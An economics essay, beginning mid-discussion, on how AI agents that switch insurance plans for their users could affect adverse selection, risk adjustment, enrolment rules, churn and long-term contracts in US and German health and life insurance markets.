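Brokers with the predictions sold 14% more insurance, measured by premiums, mainly because they concentrated on the most promising customers. Among their customers, 1% more cover went with about 0.4% higher claims, which is a sign of adverse selection. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. Among customers of brokers without the predictions, those who bought more cover didn't claim noticeably more.

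The AI's predictions were unrelated to later claims, so it hadn't simply picked out sick people. Liu concluded that brokers put more effort into selling and less into asking about health. The effect was weaker among brokers who worked with only a few insurers and so had more to lose by sending them bad risks. This mechanism depends on insurers using health information to accept or price customers, which ACA insurers are not allowed to do. It could matter for life insurance if AI switching agents replace brokers. An agent that fills in an application from complete medical records might give the insurer better information than a broker does, but one that answers only what the form asks might give it less.

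Selling insurance through software can also attract healthier people. *The risk screening effect of digital insurance distribution* (2024) compared policies sold online and offline, and found lower risks among online buyers of term life, endowment and disease insurance, even after controlling for everything the insurer could observe. Most of the difference came from low-risk people who were new to insurance. An insurer might therefore welcome switching agents, at least at first, because the people who use them may be lower-risk.

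### Offers and questions aimed at agents

Insurers have spent decades learning how to appeal to people, and they would have to adapt these methods to agents. A free gym membership may influence an agent whose user runs, but a television advertisement won't. An insurer that sets conditions for agents' access could also choose which details to show them first, or answer some requests more slowly than others.

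An agent's questions could reveal its user's health to insurers. If it asks five insurers whether they cover Copaxone, each learns that the user probably has multiple sclerosis and would probably be unprofitable. They have to sell her a plan if she applies, but they don't have to remind her agent about a missing document or offer her a welcome bonus. An insurer could also ask agents for a full list of prescriptions "to find the right plan" and use it to decide whom to pursue. An agent could protect its user by downloading every plan's complete drug list and comparing them itself, if insurers publish the lists in a form it can read.

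Insurers' own AI may become a reason to choose a plan. For example, software that detects kidney disease early could save an insurer a lot of money on dialysis, but an agent that has seen a worrying blood test would also pick that insurer's plan for its user. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that competing insurers may weaken such services to avoid attracting people at high risk, but only when those people value the services more than others do. If patients can't buy the missing service elsewhere, more of them become ill, so the harm isn't limited to how people are distributed among insurers.

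### How far better risk adjustment would help

One reply is that regulators can improve the risk adjustment formula until it no longer matters which plan people choose. Risk adjustment already achieves much of this. Geruso and colleagues found that it made most types of patient about equally profitable, and in the California simulations the most generous plans nearly disappeared without it. More data would help further. In the cancer example, a formula that separated remission from chemotherapy would pay 6 for the patient in remission and 13 for the patient in chemotherapy, so plans would have no reason to prefer either.

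Until the formula makes that distinction, agents could sort patients even if no insurer advertises or changes its drug list. If they sent everyone having chemotherapy to the plan with the most specialists and everyone in remission to a cheaper plan, both plans would receive 9.5 per patient, but the first would lose 3.5 on each patient and the second would gain 3.5. The first plan would then have to raise its premium or offer fewer specialists. So a formula that works well when customers choose a little carelessly may not be good enough once agents choose well for them.

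Regulators could close the remaining gaps by reimbursing insurers for each patient's actual costs, but insurers would then have no reason to bargain with hospitals or question unnecessary scans. Reimbursing part of the largest bills is a compromise. The ACA's temporary reinsurance programme did this in 2015, covering half of each patient's claims between $45,000 and $250,000, but insurers still lost $14,000 per patient taking biological response modifiers. A more detailed risk adjustment formula also gives insurers more to gain from recording extra diagnoses. CMS has found that private Medicare plans do this more than doctors in the traditional programme, for example by recording "diabetes with complications" where others would record only diabetes.

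Even a perfect risk adjustment formula only moves money between insurers, and only for people who are insured. If a healthy man's agent moves him from a gold plan to a bronze plan, his new insurer pays into the transfers on his behalf, so his premium still helps cover the gold plan's sick members. If the agent drops his insurance altogether, nobody pays in for him, and the average cost per remaining member rises.

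## Switching, joining and leaving during the year

Annual enrolment makes people choose a health plan before they know what care they will need that year. If they could switch every month, they could wait for a diagnosis or referral before choosing a plan, and a switching agent could act on it the same day. They could also go without insurance until they needed it.

### When the deductible starts again

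Suppose two members of a plan with a $1,000 deductible can move in July to a similar plan that costs $40 a month less. One hasn't seen a doctor all year, so he would save $240 over the remaining six months. The other has already paid her full deductible and needs regular treatment. The new plan's deductible starts from zero, so she would pay another $1,000 and end up $760 worse off. A good agent would move only him.

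If the plans are otherwise the same,

gain = months left × monthly saving − deductible paid twice

With ten months left, switching saves $400, so anyone who would have to pay less than $400 of the deductible again gains by it. That limit falls to $240 by July and $80 by November, while more and more of the sick members have paid the full $1,000. The group that gains by leaving therefore becomes healthier as the year goes on.

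These departures can make the old plan lose money. Say it has 80 healthy members who cost $200 a month each and 20 sick members who cost $2,000 each, so it charges the average, $560. If half the healthy members leave in July, the average cost of the remaining 60 members rises to $800. ACA insurers set their premiums for the whole year, so the plan loses $240 a month on each member until January, or about $86,000 in all, unless risk adjustment makes up the difference. If the new insurer had to count what customers had already paid towards their deductible, the sick members could leave too, but the new insurer would have to pay up to $1,000 more for each of them.

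Monthly switching also lets people buy generous cover just before they use it. For example, a gold plan might cost $200 a month more than a bronze plan and have a deductible of $500 instead of $5,000. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of needing an operation next year. If she must choose for the whole year, gold costs her $2,400 more and saves her $450 on average, so she will probably choose bronze. If she can switch monthly, she can start in bronze and move to gold only if she needs the operation. If she learns in June that she does, she can join gold for July and August, pay $400 extra, save $4,500 and go back to bronze in September. Few people would plan this carefully, but an agent that can read its user's calendar could do it easily. The gold plan would fill up with people about to have operations, and its premium would rise for members who need generous cover all year.

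### Which plan to have, and whether to have one

The woman in this example stays insured all year, but a healthy man might cancel his insurance in July, and risk adjustment can't replace the premium he stops paying. The main deterrent is that he would have to wait for the next enrolment period if he fell ill. If he could rejoin on the first of any month, he would risk only a few weeks of medical bills, and an agent that only minimised his spending might well cancel his cover.

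Economists call the decision whether to buy insurance the *extensive margin* and the choice between plans the *intensive margin*. *The Two-Margin Problem in Insurance Markets* (Geruso, Layton and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy that reduces adverse selection on one margin can make it worse on the other.

Suppose a bronze plan has 100 members with average claims of $3,000 a year and a gold plan has 50 members with average claims of $6,000. Each plan charges its own average, so gold costs $3,000 more. The state then introduces a fine for going without insurance. Fifty healthy people, with expected claims of $1,000 each, will now pay up to $3,000 for insurance to avoid the fine, and they all choose bronze. The bronze premium falls to $2,333. But gold now costs $3,667 more than bronze, so any gold member who values it at only $3,300 more than bronze will switch. Those who switch are probably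 the healthier gold members, so the gold premium rises and others may follow.

Risk adjustment has the opposite effect. If the bronze plan pays $700 for each of its 150 members, the gold plan receives $2,100 for each of its 50. Premiums become $3,033 for bronze and $3,900 for gold. Gold now costs only $867 more, so it can keep its members. But bronze costs more than $3,000, so the fifty healthy people would rather pay the fine.

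Geruso and colleagues used data from Massachusetts to show that these trade-offs can be large enough to matter in practice. The same trade-offs apply to switching agents. An agent that enrols healthy people who had no insurance lowers the bronze premium, much as the fine does, and makes gold look expensive by comparison. If agents also move the healthier gold members to bronze, the gold plan could collapse even while the number of insured people is at a record high.

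### People who leave partway through the year

Many ACA customers already leave during the year without help from software. *Insurance without Commitment* (Diamond, Dickstein and colleagues, 2018) found that roughly 30% leave within nine months of signing up. It also found that people who dropped out spent more on health care while they had cover than in the months before they joined or after they left.

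Some of these people may have joined for a particular treatment and left after receiving it. But insurance also makes care cheaper, so people who never planned to leave would probably use more care while insured. The spending pattern alone can't separate the two explanations.

Leaving early doesn't necessarily harm the pool either. Diamond and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how much customers who leave early cost per month compared with people who stay all year. Suppose 100 year-round members cost $400 a month each, and another 30 people join for four months. If each of the 30 needs $2,400 of care, or $600 a month, the break-even monthly premium rises from $400 to $418. If each needs $1,200 of care, or $300 a month, it falls to $391.

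Diamond and colleagues estimate that a penalty encouraging people to stay for at least three and a half months would lower premiums and make consumers better off overall. This may be because longer stays spread the cost of care over more months. If someone who needs $2,400 of care stays for eight months instead of four, her cost falls from $600 to $300 a month, which helps to lower the premium. But the penalty could also discourage some people from joining. The estimate also comes from a model of human customers, most of whom probably had no detailed plan. Agents that timed each treatment and cancelled soon afterwards would raise the monthly cost of part-year members.

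### The ACA's monthly enrolment period

For a few years, the ACA marketplaces let some customers change plans every month. In 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a special enrolment period for people who qualified for subsidies and earned no more than 150% of the federal poverty line. By 2025 all but two of the states with their own marketplaces had adopted it, according to the National Health Law Program's *The Marketplace Final Rule Rolls Back Access to Marketplace Coverage and Care* (2025).

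HHS later argued that the monthly period encouraged people to wait to enrol until they were sick. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group that opposed ending the period, replied that HHS had no direct evidence of this. In the proposed rule, HHS estimated that ending the monthly period would lower premiums by 3.4%, as Wakely (2025) reported. It expected a reduction of only 0.5% from checking whether people qualified for special enrolment periods. Nobody appears to have measured the actual effect of ending the monthly period.

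Probably few people were waiting strategically, because until the end of 2025 subsidies covered the full cost of a benchmark plan for people at these incomes, so a healthy person saved nothing by staying uninsured. An agent would have signed her up at once. Most of those who joined late probably didn't know about the free cover or hadn't got round to applying. They could still have changed plans after a diagnosis, for instance to get a particular hospital, and the deductibles on their silver plans were so small that having to start a new one would hardly have deterred them.

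Since the extra subsidies expired, people at these incomes have generally had to pay something for a benchmark plan, so they could now save money by waiting to enroll. A monthly enrollment period combined with switching agents would therefore probably cause more adverse selection today than before 2026.

The monthly period is unlikely to return soon. The rule that ended it in August 2025 was due to expire after 2026, but H.R.1 denies subsidies to anyone who enrols through a special period based on income, and few people on low incomes could afford a plan without them. CMS also extended its own ban on the monthly period beyond 2026 (CMS, *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule*, 2026). Federal courts blocked several parts of the 2025 and 2027 rules in the summer of 2026, but Sullivan's *Recent Court Rulings Offer Critical Protections for ACA Marketplace Enrollees*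 (2026) doesn't list the ban among them. As of late 2026, the ban applies nationwide.

Agents would still have some opportunities during the year, after events such as a move or a marriage. The National Health Law Program cites a 2015 study by the Urban Institute, which found that fewer than 15% of uninsured people who qualified for a special period used it. An agent would notice the new address and apply. It could also cancel a healthy user's plan in November and sign her up again for January, because open enrolment on the federal marketplace runs from November 1 to January 15, as Groom Law Group (2026) notes. She would save two months' premiums and be uninsured over Christmas. Even if she simply stopped paying, an insurer could not demand the overdue premiums before covering her again, because a court struck down the provision that would have allowed it, according to *How did the 2025 Marketplace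 Integrity Rule change Marketplace enrollment?*

### Plan switches that customers didn't ask for

Frequent enrolment also gave dishonest brokers more chances to earn commissions. Insurers pay the broker named on a customer's record, so a broker could make money by enrolling people or changing their plans without asking. Plans with no premium made this easier, because a customer who never gets a bill may not notice that she has a new plan. In *City of Columbus v. Kennedy* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland recounts HHS's view that the wide availability of these plans created both the incentive and the opportunity for improper enrolments on a large scale.

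Any broker registered with the federal marketplace could look up a customer using only a name and date of birth, according to *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The broker had to confirm that the customer had consented, which could mean just ticking a box. The record showed the customer's income, employment and last four Social Security digits. CMS found brokers who made 600 to 1,000 searches in a day, or submitted more than 800 enrolments, a sign that several people may have been sharing a login.

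Complaints give some idea of the scale. In a press release, CMS (2024) reported receiving 73,884 complaints about unauthorized plan switches in the first half of 2024. GAO, which counted only complaints that CMS had confirmed, found 17,761 about unauthorized switches in 2023, 87,544 in 2024 and 29,083 in 2025. Confirmed complaints about unauthorized enrolments rose from 48,787 in 2023 to about 271,000 in 2025. Many victims probably never complained. Some found out only when they went to a doctor or received a letter about their taxes, so a complaint made in 2025 may concern an earlier year.

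In July 2024, CMS began to block brokers from changing the enrolment of anyone who wasn't already their customer, unless the broker joined a three-way call with the customer and the marketplace's call centre. In October it extended the call requirement to new applications without a verifiable Social Security number or immigration documents. Unauthorized switches fell in 2025, which suggests that the first measure worked, although the end of the monthly enrolment period that August may have helped. But unauthorized enrolments rose, which suggests that some brokers turned to people who weren't yet customers.

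The calls are a weak safeguard, because the call centre checks identity using details such as an address and a date of birth, which may be public. CMS officials told GAO that people had impersonated customers on these calls. GAO investigators invented two applicants with invalid Social Security numbers, and the calls didn't stop brokers from submitting the applications. CMS suspended 850 brokers in 2024 but reinstated them in May 2025, saying it needed to follow the required procedures more closely. From the 2028 plan year, brokers will have to use a standard consent form.

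These brokers chose customers for the commission, regardless of health, so the episode provides little evidence about adverse selection. It does show what can happen when switching takes almost no effort and someone else earns money each time. Some of the controls would work differently with AI agents. Requiring a call with the customer would stop an honest agent from switching her while she slept. Some state marketplaces send the customer a one-time passcode, but an agent with access to her messages could enter it for her, so the marketplace would still need another way to check what she had authorized.

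### Separating enrolment rules from the subsidy changes of 2026

HHS forecast that ending the monthly enrollment period would reduce premiums by 3.4%. Premiums rose sharply for 2026, after the period had ended, but this doesn't disprove the forecast, because medical costs were rising and the extra subsidies had expired. According to Sullivan, losing those subsidies more than doubled what people who relied on them had to pay.

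At least three changes affected who was in the pool in 2026. Healthier people left, which raised the average cost of those who stayed. Fewer people could wait until they were ill to join, which should have lowered it. CMS was also removing people whom brokers had enrolled without their knowledge. These people rarely made claims, so removing them would have made the pool look sicker even if no one else's health changed. Cohen's estimate that average risk rose by 6.3% combines all three effects.

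CMS also expected its 2027 rule to have opposing effects on premiums. Stricter checks on who qualified for subsidies would drive out healthier people, which would raise premiums by 1.7% to 2.4%, according to HFMA, a health care finance association. Ending the monthly enrolment period and checking eligibility for special enrolment periods would offset some of that increase. Courts have since put several of these checks on hold, so the forecast no longer reflects the rules that will apply in 2027. A better test of monthly enrolment would compare the two state marketplaces that never adopted it with similar states that did, using the years before the extra subsidies expired.

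### Who drops out when enrolment takes effort

HHS wanted people to prove that they qualified for a special enrolment period before their cover began. This should discourage people from lying to get insurance when they fall ill, but it also discourages healthy people who qualify, because they have less reason to find the paperwork than people who need treatment. Younger and healthier applicants send in the documents at much lower rates, according to the National Health Law Program, and HHS acknowledged that the checks might deter them.

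A reminder letter can be enough to bring such people back. *The Role of Behavioral Frictions in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment and Risk* (Domurat, Menashe and Yin, 2021) reports a field experiment, run with California's marketplace, that sent letters to randomly chosen households among 87,000 that had not yet picked a plan. A reminder of the deadline raised enrolment by 1.3 percentage points, or 16%, and lowered the average predicted medical cost of those who enrolled by 5.1%. To lower the average that much, the people the letter brought in must have had predicted costs about 37% below those of the people who would have enrolled anyway.

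Shepard and Wagner (2025) studied what happens when enrolling gets harder in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* Before the ACA, Massachusetts automatically chose a plan for people who qualified for free insurance but hadn't picked one. When the state stopped, these people had to take one extra step to get cover, and enrolment fell by 33%. Those who missed out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor.

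Shepard and Wagner argue that people who place a low value on insurance also tend to cost little to cover. They say this defeats, for insurance, the defence of paperwork that economists sometimes make, which is that the people who give up are those who value a benefit least. If a man would value cover at $1,000 a year and would claim $600, the paperwork that keeps him out saves $600 in claims but loses $1,000 in value. If premiums are based on the pool's average cost, the other members also lose his contribution.

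An agent that filled in the forms could therefore improve the pool. But software that makes joining easier can also make leaving easier, and the price of cover affects whether an agent enrols its user or cancels. In Massachusetts the cover was free, so dropping it would have saved the user nothing. If a healthy man has to pay $300 a month and his agent compares that only with his expected medical spending, it will probably cancel. Generous subsidies make it more likely that agents bring healthy people into the pool and keep them there.

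Keeping people enrolled will take more work from 2028, when H.R.1 will end subsidies for customers whose plans renew automatically without their confirming their income. Even if most customers confirm it, some healthy people won't, and their premiums will rise to the full price. An agent could confirm the information for them each autumn.

The federal marketplace used to switch some customers' plans automatically, much as a switching agent would. People on lower incomes can get extra help with deductibles and other costs only if they choose a silver plan, but some of them were in bronze plans. From 2024, HealthCare.gov could move these customers to a silver plan when they renewed automatically, if the plan had the same network of doctors and cost them no more after subsidies. CMS ended the practice from 2026, citing respect for customers' choices and the confusion the changes could cause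 (*2025 Marketplace Integrity and Affordability Final Rule*, 2025). Choosing bronze when a better plan costs no more is probably a mistake in most cases, though, and an agent with the customer's permission could correct it without overriding their choice.

### What churn itself costs

A move can harm the customer even if it leaves the average health of both pools unchanged. The new insurer may not cover her doctor, and she may need fresh approval for a drug she has taken for years. GAO lists lost access to doctors and medicines among the harms of unauthorized switches, and a customer who chose to move could face the same problems. An agent could check the drug list and the network before moving her, but if she had to change doctors, the new one wouldn't know her as well as one who had treated her for ten years.

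Each move also costs the insurer money, and monthly switching would leave little time to earn it back. If setting up a new member costs $120 and she stays for three months, that adds $40 a month, which would cancel the whole saving in the July example. Insurers could reduce this cost through automation.

Churn also weakens an insurer's incentive to keep its members healthy. Suppose a programme to prevent diabetes costs $300 per member and saves $150 in medical bills in each of the following five years. If 90% of members stay from one year to the next, the insurer can expect to save about $553 per member. If only half stay, it can expect to save about $145, less than the programme costs, and will probably cancel it. Most of the $750 in total savings would go to other insurers that didn't pay for the programme. Risk adjustment can weaken the incentive further, because an insurer that prevents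 diabetes also gives up the extra payment for a member who has it.

Many Americans get health insurance through work, and an employer that expects its staff to leave soon has less to gain from improving their health. Consistent with this, *Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Employment-Based Health Insurance System* (Fang and Gavazza, 2011) found that workers in industries where people change jobs more often had lower medical spending during their careers and higher spending in retirement. These people were changing employers as well as insurers, and the effects of changing jobs may differ from those of changing plans alone. The losses also took decades to appear, so a study of switching agents that ran for only a few years would miss them.

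Less friction can also reduce churn. *Unhealthy Insurance Markets* (Cebul, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2011) studies how employers buy health insurance when offers are hard to compare. Insurers could charge employers different prices for the same cover, and an employer that was overpaying would leave once it found a better offer. The paper estimates that these search frictions raised the turnover of employer groups by 64%, which reduced insurers' incentives to invest in members' future health.

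If agents made every price easy to find, insurers would have to charge similar prices for similar plans, and customers would have less reason to switch. Frequent switching might then occur mostly while prices adjusted. It is more likely to subside among healthy customers with stable needs than among people whose best plan changes with each diagnosis, and it would subside only if agents ignored small savings.

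## Long-term policies that depend on people staying

Where insurers price by health, customers who buy a new policy each year bear all of the reclassification risk. If a man develops heart disease, his policy covers this year's claims but not the higher premiums that follow. If the illness lasts for decades, those premiums can cost him far more than the first year's bills would have without insurance.

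After someone is diagnosed with heart disease, a switching agent can only find them the cheapest policy available to people with that condition. To get a better price, they would have needed to sign a long-term contract while they were healthy. An insurer can afford to offer such contracts only if enough of the customers who remain healthy keep their policies.

### When healthy customers can leave

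Suppose an insurer sells health cover for two periods, and ignore interest. Everyone has expected claims of $1,000 in the first period. In the second, half the customers still have expected claims of $1,000 and the other half have $5,000. Nobody knows in advance who will fall ill. Expected claims over both periods are $4,000 per person, so a level premium of $2,000 per period breaks even if everyone stays.

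If switching is free, the healthy half leave after the first period for a $1,000 policy elsewhere. For every two original customers, the insurer made $2,000 in the first period and now loses $3,000 on the one who is ill. It can't recover the loss by raising her premium, because the contract binds the insurer but not its customers.

To keep healthy customers, the insurer can charge no more than $1,000 in the second period, so it must charge $3,000 in the first. The extra $2,000 from each of the two customers covers the $4,000 shortfall on the one who falls ill. If the healthy customer leaves anyway, the insurer loses nothing, because her second-period premium would only have matched her claims.

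A switching cost of k dollars lets the insurer spread the premiums more evenly:

first premium = 3,000 − k

later premium = 1,000 + k

With a switching cost just above $1,000, the level premium of $2,000 works again. If agents then cut the switching cost to $200, the first premium has to rise to $2,800. People who can't pay that much at the start can still buy partial protection, and the table shows what they would get if switching were free.

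| First premium | Later premium if healthy | Later premium if ill | Total paid by someone who falls ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| $2,333 | $1,000 | $2,333 | $4,667 |
| $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |

The first row shows two yearly policies. In the second and third rows, the insurer expects healthy customers to leave for a $1,000 policy and sets its prices accordingly. A family that can afford only $2,000 at the start would pay $2,000 later if inertia kept everyone in the pool. With free switching, it pays $3,000 if someone falls ill and $1,000 if not. Before knowing whether anyone will fall ill, most families would probably prefer the certain $2,000.

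As with the top-up policy, agents can raise premiums for people who don't use one. If half of the healthy customers have agents and leave, a level premium has to be $2,143 to break even. Healthy customers without agents pay the increase too, as long as their switching cost is high enough to keep them from leaving.

### Term life insurance in the United States

American life insurers price their policies much as this example predicts. In *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, Hendel and Lizzeri studied term life insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set number of years. They had each policy's full schedule of future premiums, so they could see how much of the cost customers paid in the early years. Every type of contract was front-loaded, and those with level premiums protected customers almost completely against reclassification risk.

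Hendel and Lizzeri also found that customers were less likely to drop policies with more front-loading, and that these policies had a lower present value of premiums over the whole period of cover. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. An insurer that keeps its healthy customers can charge less in total to someone who never leaves. But some of the difference in departures may arise because people who expect to keep a policy for a long time have more reason to choose a front-loaded one.

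### Private health insurance in Germany

Germany has the world's largest market for long-term health policies. Most residents belong to the public system, but civil servants, the self-employed and people with high incomes can opt out and buy private insurance. Almost nine million people have done so. The insurer may turn an applicant down or charge her more for poor health. Once she joins, it can't cancel her policy or raise her premium because she has fallen ill, but she can leave. Many people keep the same policy until they die.

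Atal, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *German Long-Term Health Insurance*, used records of 620,000 policyholders at one large insurer to work out what such a contract has to cost. In their model, a customer leaves as soon as another insurer offers her a lower premium, and switching costs her nothing. The insurer takes this into account:

premium = expected claims while she stays ÷ expected years she stays

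Both amounts are discounted for time. The same calculation produced the $2,333 in the table, but here it covers a lifetime. The resulting premiums are close to what the insurer charges.

Under a long-term contract, a 25-year-old in the healthiest of seven classes has expected claims of $1,473 a year and pays $3,973. The other $2,500 goes towards the higher claims she can expect later. A 25-year-old in the third class has expected claims of $6,019 and pays $7,563. In the sickest class, the premium equals the expected claims of $54,930. Long-term contracts therefore offer little to people who are already seriously ill at 25. Atal and colleagues say that any country relying on such contracts must find another way to cover them.

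The model's customers behave as if they had perfect switching agents, yet few ever switch, because most start in the best health class and a new policy at 40 would usually cost more than the one they took out at 25. This suggests that the German contract could survive agents, since its price already allows for customers who leave whenever they can save money. German law also makes it almost impossible to return to the public system after the age of 55, so people can't buy cheap private cover while they are young and then switch to public insurance in old age, which would save them the most.

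The drawback is that people pay most of the extra cost when they are young and earn less. For a healthy 25-year-old with 13 years of schooling, whose income will probably rise steeply, the best contract would charge only $1,895 at first and more in middle age. Atal and colleagues measured the effect by asking what constant yearly spending, after premiums, people would consider as good as each arrangement. These are their estimates when no one's yearly claims can exceed about $24,600:

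| Arrangement | 10 years of schooling | 13 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly policies priced by health | $14,504 | $22,123 |
| German contract | $21,164 | $25,079 |
| Best long-term contract that customers can leave | $21,930 | $26,064 |
| Full protection and evenly spread spending | $22,979 | $34,159 |

The German contract comes within 4% of the best long-term contract for both education groups. Its advantage over yearly policies is worth $6,660 a year to people with less schooling, but only $2,956 to those with more. Without the limit on claims, yearly policies do far worse, because a premium of $54,930 can exceed a person's income. Most countries would protect people from that somehow, so the figures with the limit are probably the better guide.

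Premiums under the guarantee still rose by an average of 2.6% a year between 2012 and 2022, according to industry figures that Atal and colleagues cite. Insurers raise premiums when medical costs grow or interest rates fall, but everyone in a plan shares the increase, whatever their health.

An agent has to take this guarantee into account when it compares policies. If a German-style contract competed with yearly policies priced by health, an agent that looked only at this year's premium would move the healthy 25-year-old from the $3,973 policy to one costing $1,473. She would then be without the guarantee if she later fell ill. Atal and colleagues note that people who give too much weight to the present may also reject front-loaded contracts.

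### Pricing by health or community rating

Regulators could stop agents from sorting customers by risk in a community-rated market by letting insurers charge each person according to their health. But people would then face reclassification risk, the risk that their premiums rise when their health worsens, which is probably a larger problem. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) simulated a health insurance exchange with yearly contracts in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*. When insurers couldn't price by health, the exchange unravelled completely, even if they could charge older people more. When insurers could use some health information, the welfare loss from reclassification risk was five times the loss from adverse selection.

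Long-term contracts could in principle avoid both costs. *The Welfare Effects of Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts*, a later study by Handel, Hendel and Whinston, found that such contracts come close to ideal for people whose income after medical costs stays flat, even if customers can leave at any time. People whose income grows would prefer ACA-style community rating, because front-loading makes them pay more early on, when they have the least money. A large enough switching cost can change this comparison by allowing a lower first premium, so agents that removed that cost would weaken the case for long-term contracts among people with rising incomes.

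### Life insurance priced on people giving up

The extra early payments in the German contract help customers who later fall ill. In much of American life insurance, such payments also help customers who keep paying. A policy *lapses* when the customer stops paying and loses the cover. About one in 14 American term policies lapses each year. At that rate, fewer than a quarter of customers would keep a 20-year policy to the end.

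Insurers count on some customers letting their policies lapse when they set premiums. Suppose a life policy has expected claims of $200 in the first period and $1,200 in the second. If everyone keeps it, the level premium is $700 per period. If half of the customers forget the second payment, whatever their health, the insurer expects to pay $800 per original customer and collects an average of one and a half premiums from each, so it can charge $533. The people who forget have paid $333 more than their expected claims, which lowers the premium for everyone else.

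Gottlieb and Smetters (2021) argue in *Lapse-based insurance* that this describes the American market better than the standard theory, in which customers foresee how likely they are to leave. They surveyed customers of a large insurer and found that new buyers thought they were much less likely to let their policies lapse than the insurer's records implied. Of the recent lapses in the survey, 37.8% were due to forgetfulness and 15.4% to an unexpected need for money.

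An agent would pay the premiums on time. If everyone in the example had one, nobody would lapse, and the insurer would lose $333 on each policy it had already sold at $533. New policies would cost $700. Forgetful customers would keep their coverage, but reliable customers would lose a discount they probably didn't know they had.

Agents could also make the insurer's calculation wrong without changing the lapse rate. Suppose the $1,200 is an average across customers, half of them healthy with expected claims of $400 each and half sick with expected claims of $2,000 each. If agents move the healthy half to new $400 policies, half of the customers lapse, just as the insurer expected. But the customers who remain cost $2,000 each, and the insurer loses $400 per original customer, more than if nobody had lapsed. An insurer that sees the lapse rate it expected may not notice the problem until the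 claims arrive.

Who bears these losses depends on the contract. If the premium is guaranteed, the insurer bears them. *Lapse-supported pricing* reports that in long-term care insurance, the insurer can raise premiums for the remaining customers if fewer people leave than it expected. The paper also finds pricing based on lapses in disability insurance and in term policies without guaranteed premiums. Where insurers can raise premiums this way, agents that kept some customers from forgetting to pay could raise the premiums of all the others.

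A customer who no longer wants a policy may also be able to sell it. Suppose a 70-year-old woman pays $2,000 a year for a policy that will pay $100,000 when she dies. She needs money, and she has an illness that will probably kill her within about five years. If she lets the policy lapse, she may get little or nothing. An investor could pay her $50,000, pay about $10,000 in remaining premiums and later collect the $100,000. She might never think to look for a buyer, but her AI agent could ask several for bids the same day.

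An insurer loses more when a customer sells a policy to an investor than when an ordinary customer remembers to pay, because investors prefer policies on people who are likely to die soon. Gottlieb and Smetters (2012) report in *Narrow Framing and Life Insurance* that life insurers have lobbied to ban this resale market. A ban would keep premiums lower for people who hold on to their policies, but sick people who need cash couldn't sell theirs. Insurers wouldn't have this problem with the two-period health contract, because its price assumes that everyone who falls ill will stay.

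### A payment that moves with the customer

Front-loading protects sick customers but also ties them to their insurer. In the two-period example, a woman who has fallen ill pays her current insurer $1,000 and would pay any other insurer $5,000. If her insurer is slow to approve treatment, she can't credibly threaten to leave. *Commitment versus Flexibility and Sticky Prices* (Paluszynski and Yu, 2022) describes a related problem in life insurance, where long-term contracts lock customers in and the insurer can profit by breaking its earlier pricing plans.

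*Time-Consistent Health Insurance* (Cochrane, 1995) proposes a way around this. When illness raises a customer's premiums, her insurer pays her a lump sum equal to the present value of the increase. In the two-period example, the insurer would pay $4,000 to each person who had fallen ill. She could then buy the $5,000 policy from any company and spend only $1,000 of her own money. Her agent could switch her between insurers any number of times without harming a pool, because each new insurer would receive a premium that covered her full expected cost. The payment works like risk adjustment, except that the money goes to the customer instead of her insurer.

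In a 2009 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Cochrane considers a healthy 25-year-old man with expected medical costs of $2,000 a year and a 1% chance of developing a condition that would raise them to $10,000. Cochrane puts the present value of the extra $8,000 a year at $148,370, so insuring against the risk costs about $1,484. With $2,000 for ordinary medical cover, the man pays $3,484 in the first year. If he falls ill, the insurer pays the $148,370 into an account that he can use only for medical premiums and expenses. This restriction makes faking a diagnosis less tempting and lets the insurer take money back if he recovers.

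The proposal makes switching safe but doesn't make protection cheaper at the start. In the two-period example, the first premium is still $3,000, which is $1,000 for current claims plus $2,000 for a 50% chance of a $4,000 payment. The insurer could lower it to $2,000 only if healthy customers paid $1,000 when they left, which would amount to a minimum term.

The initial cost may be smaller in practice. Cochrane cites estimates by Herring and Pauly that a low-risk 25-year-old man would pay $800 a year for medical cover and another $687 for protection against reclassification, which would nearly double his premium. The $2,500 of front-loading in Germany is much higher, partly because the German contract also saves for the ordinary costs of old age.

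Setting the size of the payment is harder. The old insurer would want to classify a departing customer as healthy, and the new one would want to classify her as sick. Cochrane suggests using a simple scale of risk, with contracts that pay, for example, $50,000 to someone who moves from category 3 to category 5. He also suggests frequent small settlements to keep disputes small. But people in the same category can have very different costs, as with cancer patients in remission and those having chemotherapy. An agent would identify which insurers overcharged or undercharged for its user's condition. A new drug could also make the illness more expensive to treat after the insurer had paid. The insurer could promise to cover future premium increases instead of paying a lump sum, but this would tie the customer to it again for that part of her protection.

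Another objection is that customers might hide what they know about their health. Cochrane replies that an insurer with a full medical history and a careful examination would know about as much as the patient, and that hiding the history is fraud. This answer is reasonable for conditions that doctors have recorded, but weaker when a patient has noticed a symptom and told only her agent.

The proposal also can't insure people who are already ill. Cochrane would have the government put money into their accounts, and would let parents buy cover for children before birth. The public cost could be large at the start, when nobody would have had a chance to buy the insurance.

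### Germany's experiment with portable reserves

Germany has tried a simpler version. Its private insurers build up reserves from each customer's early premiums, which by the mid-2010s came to about $24,000 per person. Before 2009, a customer who left lost her share. Since then, insurers have had to transfer a standard part of it to the new company, but most people who already had policies when the rule changed could use this right only if they cancelled between January and June 2009. The amount transferred doesn't depend on the customer's health, and the new insurer can still examine her and charge her more or refuse her.

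*Exit, Voice or Loyalty?* (Atal, Fang and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 300,000 customers of one insurer from 2005 to 2011. About 6.5% left for other insurers each year before the reform, with no clear increase afterwards. But the share who changed plans within the company rose from 4.8% in 2008 to 17.3% in 2009, then fell to 6.8% in 2010. People who switched after the reform were on average less healthy than earlier switchers. Before the reform, people who changed plans usually had to accept much less generous cover, and afterwards the reduction was smaller.

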